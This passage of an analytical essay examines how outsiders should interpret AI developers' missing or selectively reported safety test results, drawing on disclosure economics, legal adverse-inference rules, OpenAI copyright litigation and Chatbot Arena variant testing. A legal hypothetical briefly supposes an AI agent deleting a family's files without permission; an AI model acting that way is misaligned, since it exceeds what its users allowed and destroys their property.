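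Suppose that publishing a very high hacking score would raise a developer's value by $10 billion if the investors' view prevailed and lower it by the same amount if the regulators' view did. A very low score would have the opposite effects, and a middling score would change little either way. If the developer stays silent, outsiders treat it as an average of all silent developers, who include both extremes, so neither audience reacts strongly. Developers with extreme scores therefore prefer silence, and those with middling scores publish. A missing score could mean that the model is either very good or very bad at hacking.

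Disagreement in the audience isn't enough to keep firms silent. *Silence is Safest*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that a firm that didn't mind risk would care only about the average payoff from each result. It could then rank results from best to worst, and silence would unravel as before. The same would happen if a developer could predict how investors and regulators would react. A system card reaches both at the same time, so the developer could add up the gains and losses. The theory fits best when a developer cannot tell whether regulators will act on what it publishes.

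In *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2024) found a similar pattern using a different model. In their model, firms release moderate news and suppress extreme news when their preferences depend less on the facts than their audience's do.

Some of the best performers keep quiet in practice as well as in these models. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona began giving restaurants hygiene grades from A to D and let them choose whether to have the grades posted. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants posted a grade online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, as the unravelling argument implies. But among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that only just qualified.

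Bederson and colleagues think countersignalling best explains the behaviour of the cleanest restaurants. A restaurant with a strong reputation can set itself apart from middling ones by not bothering to prove itself. *False Modesty* considers the related possibility that customers treat boasting about good news as bad news. Bond and Zeng support their own theory with the restaurant evidence and a study in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the middle ones the most likely.

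Countersignalling works only if the audience has other ways of judging quality. Diners can ask their friends about a restaurant or see whether its tables are full. Someone trying a new AI model can likewise see whether it writes good code, so a leading developer may not need to advertise the model's coding ability. But the same person can't easily tell whether the model would help an expert build a weapon. A good reputation is therefore a weak explanation for a missing safety result.

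### Choosing not to test

In all these models, whether a firm has a result is fixed, but a developer can decide whether to run a test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) examined this decision in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), summarizing the research on disclosure in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News*, cite the 1984 paper for the point that sellers may avoid learning about their products so that nobody can demand the results.

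The earlier model, with safety spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows how a duty to publish can create this temptation. Suppose disclosure is voluntary, testing is free and secret, and outsiders think that half of developers have tested. A developer that doesn't test stays silent and gets a rating of 0.41. One that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which gives it an average rating of 0.59, so it does better by testing.

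Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result, and all of them comply. A developer that tests gets an average rating of 0.5, because it must publish bad results as well as good ones. Outsiders know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they rate it at 0.5 too. Testing no longer gives a developer any advantage, so even a small cost would deter it. Arnold and Llerena's worry that companies would skip risk assessments follows from the same logic. A duty to publish works better when combined with a duty to test.

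The disclosure model leaves out some of the reasons AI developers have to run tests. They need to know what safeguards an AI model requires, they have committed to certain tests in their own frameworks, and an accident could harm them far more than an embarrassing score. These reasons are probably strong for the dangers listed in a framework and weaker for the rest. Outsiders should hesitate to rate an untested AI model as average, because a developer may avoid a test when its staff suspect the result will be bad.

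A developer that tests its model can choose a test that reveals little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to produce. They also found that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A system card that reports only that a model is below a danger threshold gives a pass/fail result, usually against a threshold the developer set.

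Penalties for hiding results can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely. This happens because buyers who expect compensation have less reason to avoid a silent seller, so the result may not apply to a fine paid to the state.

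### Readers who trust too much

Unravelling also fails if the audience doesn't think badly of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do in a Harvard Business School laboratory. Their main sessions had 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

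If everyone reasoned like Grossman's buyers, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would assume that any unreported number was 1. Senders actually reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s.

In two of the experiment's three conditions, those without feedback, senders with a 2 did slightly better by staying silent, because receivers then guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average. Receivers knew that senders hid nearly all the 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. They thought senders disclosed about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was above 40%, so they were too ready to believe that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3.

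In the third condition, players learned after every round what the number had been and how the receiver had guessed. The average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and by the last 15 rounds receivers had almost stopped guessing too high. Without feedback, players who took turns as sender and receiver were as trusting as those who kept one role. Showing players a table of how often everyone had reported each number didn't improve their guesses, and neither did multiplying the payments by ten.

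The results also show that receivers can be too suspicious. The reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7. A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 would have been too harsh, because many senders were hiding a 2. When audiences are trusting, firms with mediocre results can keep quiet without much penalty, so silence no longer implies that a firm's results are the worst.

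Film studios seem to profit from similar trust. They usually show films to critics before release but withhold about one in ten, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). In *To Review or Not to Review*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, withholding went with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed by the withheld films. The researchers note in a companion paper that these films tended to be below average, so audiences should have expected less of them. They accept that the revenue comparison may be partly misleading, since studios may choose to withhold films that would have sold well anyway.

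People who read system cards have even less chance to correct their judgment than filmgoers, who find out whether a film was bad when they see it. People outside the company usually never learn what a missing result would have shown, so a reader who is too trusting or too suspicious can stay that way for years.

### Which premises hold for AI developers

Outsiders can often be fairly sure that a result exists if the developer committed to the test in its framework or reported it for an earlier model. For other tests, they are mostly guessing. A developer can publish a summary of a result with little effort or risk, although revealing the prompts and methods behind it may be risky.

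Outsiders usually can't check what a developer publishes. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Many statements about AI risk are more like the doctor's claim. Even an exact score can be hard to confirm, because the developer may have switched off safeguards for the test or used tools it keeps to itself. If readers can't tell a careful test from a weak one, a developer with a bad model can use a weak one to publish a reassuring score. A developer with a good model then gains less by publishing, so unravelling may never start.

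How much people agree on what counts as good depends on the subject. Almost everyone wants a model that doesn't deceive its users, and few customers would pay extra for help with biological weapons. There is less agreement about hacking and automated AI research, because developers sell or use some of the same abilities that worry regulators. Regulators and specialist journalists may be harder to fool than students in a laboratory, but they get little of the feedback that taught those students to be suspicious.

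The premises are therefore most nearly true when a developer has reported results from a test before, everyone agrees on which result would be good, and a summary would reveal nothing dangerous. If a developer published deception results for its last model but omits them for the next, readers have reason to suspect a disappointing result. They can infer less from a missing hacking score, because the model might be unusually strong or unusually weak, and almost nothing about the result when the developer withholds only the test prompts.

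## Adverse inference in law: drawing a conclusion and imposing a penalty

Suppose a factory owner refuses to give a court the inspection report on a machine that injured someone. The judge may conclude that the report was probably unfavourable, because an owner with a reassuring report would have produced it. Or the judge may treat the machine as faulty because the owner refused, whatever the report contained. Lawyers call both an adverse inference, but the first is a claim about the facts and may be mistaken. The second is a penalty, or a presumption (a legal rule that treats something as true until the other side disproves it), and it can be fair even if the machine was sound.

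The same ambiguity arises when critics call for an adverse inference against an AI developer that withholds its test results. They may mean that the results were probably bad, or that the developer should face the same consequences as if they had been bad. Courts and regulators do both, but the conditions for drawing the conclusion are very different from those for imposing the penalty.

### The missing recruiters at Royal Mail

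A British employment case shows what is needed to draw a factual conclusion from missing evidence. Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail between 2011 and 2015 and got none of them. He sued for race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers as witnesses, but none of the recruiters who had rejected him. The managers knew how recruitment generally worked and could suggest what the recruiters had probably been thinking, but they didn't know the recruiters' actual reasons. The employment tribunal dismissed his claim of direct discrimination. Efobi argued on appeal that the tribunal should have held the recruiters' absence against the company.

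The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Leggatt (2021), in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi*, warned against making such inferences too technical, since they ought to be "just a matter of ordinary rationality". He listed some things a tribunal would naturally consider:

- whether the witness was available
- what relevant evidence the witness could reasonably have been expected to give
- what other evidence there was on the same points
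- how much those points mattered to the case as a whole

These considerations affect one another, and Leggatt thought no set of legal rules could capture how to weigh them. But he insisted that whoever wants an adverse inference must first say precisely what it is.

One of the two inferences Efobi's lawyers proposed was that the people who got the jobs were of a different race from him. Leggatt replied that nobody can reasonably expect a company to call a witness just in case they remember something useful to the other side. He also saw no reason to think Royal Mail was trying to hide the information.

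The other proposed inference was that the recruiters knew Efobi's race when they rejected him. He had filled in the boxes for town and country of birth on the application form. But Royal Mail received thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe any recruiter had looked at those boxes. The recruiters might have testified that they did look, but their absence was no reason to assume they had looked.

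In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. There were many recruiters, some of whom worked for an outside agency, so Royal Mail might well have called none of them as witnesses whether or not they had noticed where Efobi was born. The inferences also wouldn't have helped him much, because even if the recruiters had known his race and hired people of another race, this would have shown only that discrimination was possible.

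Leggatt accepted that a failure to call the real decision-makers could justify an adverse inference in other circumstances. Efobi, however, had to show that no reasonable tribunal could have declined to draw the inferences, which is extremely hard to do.

His approach works well for a missing test result. The suspicion that "something is wrong with the model" is too vague to assess, but a reader can compare "the developer ran the biological weapons test and the model crossed the danger threshold" with the alternatives, such as that nobody ran the test. The reader can then ask whether the developer had the result, whether the release decision depended on it, and whether an outside evaluator tested the same ability.

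The recruiters' absence could also have hurt Royal Mail through the burden of proof. Under British equality law, a claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude, if it heard no other explanation, that discrimination took place. The employer then loses unless it proves that there was none. The rule exists because the employer holds the information about its own motives. Leggatt agreed that if Efobi had got past the first stage, Royal Mail might have had difficulty proving that there was no discrimination without the recruiters' evidence. It could then have lost even if the tribunal had no idea what they would have said.

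### Evidence that a party destroys

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable to that party, or telling the jury that it may or must presume so.

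The drafting committee explained why in its note to the 2015 amendment. If a party destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit, it is reasonable to think that the evidence would have hurt that party. Even gross carelessness doesn't support the same conclusion, because the lost information may have favoured either side. Assuming that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it could sway a trial in a way that the information itself never would have.

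Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing email was damaging to a company. If the company carelessly loses 10% of all its emails, whatever they contain, the chance stays at 50%. If it deletes 80% of damaging emails and 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the chance rises to 89%. Asking about intent is therefore partly asking whether the contents of the evidence affected its chance of survival.

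Under this rule, courts can punish a party for destroying evidence as well as draw conclusions about what it contained. A jury told that it *may* presume the email was damaging can still weigh the other evidence about it. But a judge can also require the jury to presume this regardless of the other evidence or, in the worst cases, end the lawsuit in the other side's favour.

### A duty rate that needn't be true

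US trade law goes further, because officials can penalise a company without deciding what the missing evidence would have shown. Foreign producers that sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices may have to pay an anti-dumping duty. The Commerce Department bases the duty on the "dumping margin", roughly the percentage by which a producer's US price is below a fair price. The department needs the producer's sales records to calculate the margin, but it has no power to seize them.

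Under the US Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, officials must use other available facts if necessary information is missing, or if a company withholds information, misses a deadline, or supplies figures they can't verify. These conditions alone don't allow officials to choose facts because they are bad for the company.

To draw an adverse inference, they must also find that the company "failed to cooperate by not acting to the best of its ability". They may then choose among the available facts in a way that goes against the company's interests, using the complaint that started the case, findings from the investigation, earlier reviews, or anything else on the record.

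Suppose a flood destroys a steel producer's records, and Commerce has calculated margins of 5%, 20% and 60% for other producers in the same proceeding. Commerce still has to set a rate for this producer, and it might use a figure in the middle. If the producer had the records and ignored the request, Commerce could choose 60%. Since 2015 the US Code has stated explicitly that officials needn't estimate what the margin would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects its "commercial reality". A 60% duty therefore doesn't mean anyone found that the producer was dumping by 60%.

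Officials don't have to show that the company meant to hide anything, either. In *Nippon Steel v United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that carelessness and inadequate record-keeping can amount to a failure to cooperate. Commerce can therefore impose an adverse rate on a careless exporter, even though an American judge can't presume that carelessly lost emails were damaging. The two rules are consistent because the judge would be drawing a conclusion about the emails, while Commerce is trying to make exporters answer its questions.

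A rate based on the best estimate would give producers with high margins little reason to answer. If Commerce gave every silent producer 20%, a producer with a true margin of 50% would save 30 percentage points by refusing to answer. If the rate were 60%, only producers with margins above 60% would gain from silence. The higher rate also makes silence stronger evidence of a high margin, provided that answering is easy. But for a small exporter, preparing the records might cost more than its American sales are worth. It would then face the 60% rate even though its refusal revealed little about its prices.

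A similar rule for AI could require a developer that withholds a mandatory test result to apply the safeguards meant for a dangerous model. That might be a sensible way to encourage disclosure. But a newspaper that reported the model as dangerous because the rule had been applied would make the same mistake as someone who read the 60% duty as a finding about prices.

### Europe's presumption of defect

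The European Union is about to apply a milder rule to software. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction of data they don't use professionally. They don't have to prove the manufacturer was negligent, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

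Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, and the family believes the developer's internal tests showed the agent deleting files without permission. Under Article 9, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court must then require the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer can't refuse simply by calling the tests a trade secret. The court must take confidentiality into account, but it can protect the tests by, for example, limiting who may see them. The developer can also ask for evidence from the family that it needs to defend itself.

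If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The court doesn't have to find that the developer was hiding bad results, and the directive's preamble describes the presumption as an incentive to comply. Unlike the exporter's 60% rate, the presumption can be rebutted with good evidence that the agent was safe. It also covers only the defect, so a family may still have to prove that the agent, and not a failing hard drive, destroyed the photographs.

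The outcome is less clear if the developer never tested how its agent handles files. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which doesn't include results from a test that nobody ran, so the developer probably hasn't failed to disclose anything. The family might then turn to another part of Article 10, which requires the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that the product was likely to be defective. No court had applied any of these provisions to a product by early December 2026, because the start date had not arrived.

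### OpenAI's deleted books

A lawsuit in New York shows how these rules work, and how slowly, when an AI company's evidence goes missing. Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for using their work without permission. OpenAI relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. As of November 2, the judge had not decided whether fair use applied (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

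The authors' dispute with OpenAI concerns two datasets of books, Books1 and Books2. In a February 2026 ruling in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the district judge recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018 (Stein, 2026). OpenAI made the datasets from these books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022.

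OpenAI's explanation of the deletion changed over time. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", and they repeated this to the court in April. In January 2025 a senior OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. The company's lawyers stopped him from saying more, citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. In June the authors formally asked for all the reasons for the deletion. Three days later OpenAI filed new versions of its 2024 letters that no longer mentioned non-use. In July its lawyers wrote that they didn't believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

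The authors see a cover-up. In a court filing, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), they allege that OpenAI consulted its lawyers and then destroyed everything it had taken from Library Genesis, and that by its own account it has never deleted any other training dataset. OpenAI (2025) called the authors' timeline misleading in a letter to the court, saying that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on these books and that it removed the datasets in July 2022. Its lawyers had earlier pointed out that no one had sued the company by then.

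In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, sided with the authors, ruling that OpenAI had given up its privilege by offering a reason and then retreating from it, and by putting its good faith at issue. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes her concern about a "selective and potentially misleading presentation of evidence".

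At a hearing in January, Stein told OpenAI that its wavering was "not a good look", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported, but three weeks later he overturned Wang's order. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with its lawyers. He criticised the company for "inartful" wording and for improperly telling a witness not to answer a question, but he didn't think this justified making it hand over the messages. He also agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown enough to establish that the messages furthered a crime, which would have removed the privilege.

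No judge has found that OpenAI deleted the books to hide evidence. Outsiders can say that OpenAI trained models on pirated books without drawing an inference, because the judge's account already includes this. To find out whether a particular book was in the datasets, it is better to check the versions of both that OpenAI later recovered and gave to the authors, although the authors say these copies are incomplete.

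It is unclear whether OpenAI deleted the datasets because it feared legal trouble. Its claim of privilege is weak evidence that it did, since lawyers claim privilege over legal advice whether or not the advice is embarrassing. American courts generally refuse to hold such a claim against a party, so that people can consult lawyers without fear. OpenAI's withdrawal of its explanation that the datasets were deleted for lack of use looks more suspicious, because a company would seem to have no reason to withdraw a true explanation. But two months earlier the authors had argued that OpenAI waived its privilege by giving this explanation, so a cautious lawyer might have withdrawn it even if it was true.

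Keeping the messages secret did limit OpenAI's defense. OpenAI told the court that it would not argue that it believed its conduct was legal. Stein held that it must keep to this if it wants to keep its privilege, so it can't have employees testify that they thought they were obeying the law. It can still dispute the facts and argue fair use.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The news publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the best evidence is its record of conversations with users. On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the New York Times, asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of withholding and destroying such evidence. Their accusations go well beyond what Wang had found or said about the same matters.

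| Subject | What the publishers allege | What Wang had found or said |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data | OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't search for their articles, although it had already done so | She found in March 2026 that OpenAI's witness was not properly prepared and that repeated objections had obstructed his questioning |
| Keeping the logs | OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and went on deleting after she ordered it to stop | She said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about "how and whether" it had obeyed |
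| Redacting the logs | OpenAI made 19 billion redactions to frustrate the publishers | She told OpenAI in January 2026 that the redactions had made the data "unusable" |

Only Wang's statement about the witness is a formal finding, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes it from her order. The others are remarks from hearings, quoted in the publishers' motion.

The motion's most specific complaint is about a sample of 20 million conversations that the two sides had agreed to use. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of these because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these make up about 9% of the sample, though the motion also gives the figure as 10%. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI resisted producing a separate set of 78 million conversations, from which it had already removed identifying details. When they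 asked about this set in May 2026, OpenAI told them the conversations had been available for inspection for over a year.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to make the company pay their costs. They also want a finding that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of their articles. OpenAI could not dispute that finding, and the jury would have to accept it.

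The court could make that finding for either of two reasons. Under Rule 37(e), it could decide that OpenAI destroyed logs to keep them from the publishers, which would be a good reason to think the logs were damaging. But another part of Rule 37 lets a judge treat facts as established because a party disobeyed an order to provide evidence. If the publishers win on that basis, the jury will have to accept that ChatGPT copied their articles extensively, but the ruling will not be evidence of how often it did.

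Many of the deletions may have had nothing to do with what the conversations contained. According to the motion, the deleted logs include conversations that users erased or held in a mode that doesn't save them. If OpenAI deleted all such conversations, those containing copied articles were no more likely to disappear than the rest, unless people who erase their chats use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI could therefore have clearly violated the order, yet the deletions might reveal little about what the missing logs contained. But the publishers claim that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. If so, the sample would understate the copying whatever OpenAI's motive was.

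OpenAI answered in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that they were complaining about routine practices in a heavily contested lawsuit, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). On its website, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company says it has been protecting its users' privacy. It also makes a similar accusation against the Times, which it says secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

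The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Wang had already put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In late November, OpenAI's web page listed court orders in its favour from August and October but didn't mention the sanctions motion. The company would probably have advertised a victory, so the omission suggests that it hadn't won, but doesn't show whether it had lost or was still waiting for a ruling.

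### Adverse inference without a court

The legal penalties described here all depend on a duty. The exporter ignored an official request, the European developer would be defying a court, and a party to an American lawsuit has to preserve evidence. An AI developer that leaves a test out of its system card has often broken no rule, so there is no violation to punish with a fine. Exceptions include the summaries that California requires and the subpoenas that its attorney general says OpenAI failed to answer properly.

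Courts can also check a party's excuses. Before ruling on whether OpenAI's legal messages furthered a crime, Wang read a sample of them in private. A journalist can ask a developer why it withheld a document but usually can't read the document to check the answer. A judge can also keep sensitive material, such as a weapons test, confidential, whereas a reporter might publish it. Withholding information from a reporter is therefore usually weaker evidence against a developer than withholding it from a judge.

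Finally, a court has to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor, so it needs rules about who loses if nobody can prove anything. A journalist or researcher can report that the answer is unknown. But some outsiders do have to decide, such as a hospital choosing an AI system. The hospital can reasonably refuse to buy from a developer that won't share its test results, just as Commerce can impose a high rate on an exporter that won't answer its questions. Neither needs to believe that the hidden information is bad.

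Outsiders can apply other parts of the law without a court. The considerations in Efobi's case are, as Leggatt said, ordinary rationality, and so is the American committee's point that what missing evidence can show depends on how it went missing. Outsiders can also use the condition that Stein set for OpenAI, which could keep its lawyers' messages secret but couldn't then rely on a belief in its own good faith. Similarly, a developer may have good reasons to keep the details of a test confidential, but it can't then expect those details to reassure outsiders. They can decline to give it credit for evidence they haven't seen without punishing it or assuming that the evidence is bad.

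The distinction between a conclusion and a penalty also applies to the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments. If OpenAI broke a promise to publish them, a regulator might be able to fine the company without deciding whether the assessments exist or what they contain.

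## How to read results the developer has chosen

Most system cards contain some test results, and those results are usually true. A developer can still mislead readers by publishing only the good ones. How much a published result should change a reader's mind therefore depends on the developer's reporting rule, the stated or unstated rule it uses to choose which results to publish.

### One empty room, three rules

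The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, shows why the rule matters. In the version in Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), one of three rooms contains $100,000 and the other two are empty. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2, revealing an empty room, and lets the contestant switch to door 3.

Suppose the host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that has no money behind it, choosing at random if there are two. The host could have done this wherever the money was, so the chance that it is behind door 1 is still one in three. Door 3 now has a two-in-three chance, so the contestant should switch. But if the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. And if the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, it must be behind door 1, and the contestant should stay.

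Readers of a system card should draw conclusions from the developer's choice to report a result, as well as from the result itself. Similarly, a game show contestant who sees the host open a door to an empty room should draw different conclusions depending on why the host opened it.

The essay also describes a coin that is equally likely to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and says that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, and it does vary widely with how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the probability is 89%. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails,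 and it is 6%.

### Six passes

Suppose a safe AI model passes each test in a series with probability 0.9, an unsafe one passes each with probability 0.6, and the results are independent. A developer's system card reports six passes and no failures.

If the developer chose six tests in advance and would have reported all of them, the likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" is:

(0.9 / 0.6)^6 = 11.4

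Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and shows six passes whenever it has at least six. The card then tells readers only that the model passed six or more of the ten. A safe model does this 99.8% of the time and an unsafe one 63.3% of the time, so the ratio is much lower:

0.998 / 0.633 = 1.6

A third developer also ran ten tests, but it shows every pass and hides every failure. Readers who know this can work out that its model failed four times, which is much more typical of an unsafe model:

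(0.9 / 0.6)^6 × (0.1 / 0.4)^4 = 0.044

| Reporting rule | What six passes favour | Chance the model is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Six tests chosen in advance, all reported | Safe, by 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Ten tests, six passes shown if there are at least six | Safe, by 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| Ten tests, every pass shown and every failure hidden | Unsafe, by 22 to 1 | 4% |

The second developer's rule makes good results weaker evidence of safety, but it makes bad results stronger evidence against it. If that developer couldn't show six passes out of ten, the odds would shift towards "unsafe" by more than 200 to 1, because a safe model almost never does so badly. Selection therefore doesn't always leave readers worse informed, provided they know the rule. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found that the best results from a larger set can be more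 or less informative than the same number chosen at random, depending on how the results are distributed.

### When nobody knows how many tests there were

Readers often don't know how many tests the developer ran, and even a few hidden tests greatly weaken the evidence. If the developer reports six passes whenever it has at least six, the likelihood ratio drops from 11.4 with six tests to 5.4 with seven, 3.1 with eight and 1.6 with ten. With fifteen tests it is 1.03, so the six passes are almost no evidence. They are no evidence at all if the developer keeps running new tests until it has six passes, because any model will eventually pass six.

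A reader who thinks that six tests and ten tests are equally likely might be tempted to average the two ratios, which gives about 6.5. That would be a mistake. The reader should average the probabilities of seeing six passes, first for a safe model and then for an unsafe one, and divide the first average by the second:

(0.531 + 0.998) / 2 ÷ (0.047 + 0.633) / 2 = 2.25

The answer is much closer to 1.6 than to 11.4 because getting six passes from ten tests is easier than getting six from six. Seeing six passes is therefore a sign that the developer ran more tests. If the reader also began by thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the chance that there were ten tests rises from 50% to 74%. Researchers who compare many studies can sometimes estimate how many results are missing, but six passes on one card provide little data for that.

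Secrecy about the number of tests can hurt an honest developer too. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* models a biased sender whose audience can't see how much research it did. The sender does more research than it would if the audience could see the amount, discloses all of it, and ends up worse off. Likewise, a developer that ran only six tests and passed them all may struggle to convince suspicious readers that it didn't run ten, so it would benefit from being able to prove the number.

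Readers can also be too suspicious. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. Under the second developer's rule, six passes are still evidence of safety, though weak. To treat them as a bad sign, a reader needs a reason to think the developer would have shown more if it could. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of a salesman who lists true signs that a box contains a diamond. The listener should become more confident with each sign, then less confident when the salesman stops, because he has probably run out. Similarly, if a developer that usually fills its cards with good results publishes only a few, readers can infer that it probably had no more to show.

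### Readers who underestimate selection

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people allow for this kind of choice. The participants were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, and saw the letters on several balls that a computer had drawn from it. The letter A was the most common in the red urn (45% of balls) and the least common in the yellow one (10%). The sender could show a receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver, who knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when that guess was high, whatever the urn's colour, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

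When senders had three balls and could show all three, they hid more than a third of them. When they had 50, they nearly always showed three because they had plenty of good ones, so a rule requiring them to show three would have changed very little. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess fell from 0.59 with three balls to 0.15 with 50.

With ten balls, however, the correlation was 0.62, so having some choice did no harm. This is probably because a sender with ten balls from the yellow urn has at least three As only 7% of the time, so three As are still strong evidence of a red urn. With 50 balls the figure is 89%, and three As are very little evidence. Similarly, a developer's best three results may be informative if it picked them from ten, but almost uninformative if it picked them from hundreds of runs.

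Receivers became more suspicious as senders had more to choose from, but not suspicious enough. In all six versions of the experiment, their guesses were too high on average, by between 5 and 12 percentage points. Their errors were about the same size whether senders selected evidence or hid it. Receivers knew exactly how many balls there were and got feedback after every round. Readers of system cards usually have neither advantage, so they may well do worse.

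Some senders were more honest than their incentives would predict. When the urn was yellow, a minority consistently declined to show the balls that would have made it look red. Some AI developers may show similar restraint, but a reader can't identify them from their good results alone.

### Letting rivals fill the gaps

An outsider doesn't have to guess what a developer left out if someone else has a reason to publish it. Courts rely on this when they hear from both prosecution and defence. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether such competition brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a well-informed decision maker who thinks strategically may not need it, because they can work out what a single source is hiding. For someone who is neither well informed nor strategic, competition isn't generally enough, but it helps most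 when the competing parties' interests are strongly opposed.

Competition between AI developers is likely to correct exaggerated claims about a model's ability more reliably than claims about its safety. If a developer leaves out a coding test on which its model did badly, a rival whose model did better has good reason to publish the comparison. Rivals have less reason to publicise the danger of a competitor's model if their own models have the same problem. They also can't easily test a competitor's model with its safeguards switched off.

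### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a request, compares answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private variants on the main leaderboard, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta also tested 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. A later version of the paper says that one developer tested 27 variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.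 The paper acknowledges that most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard.

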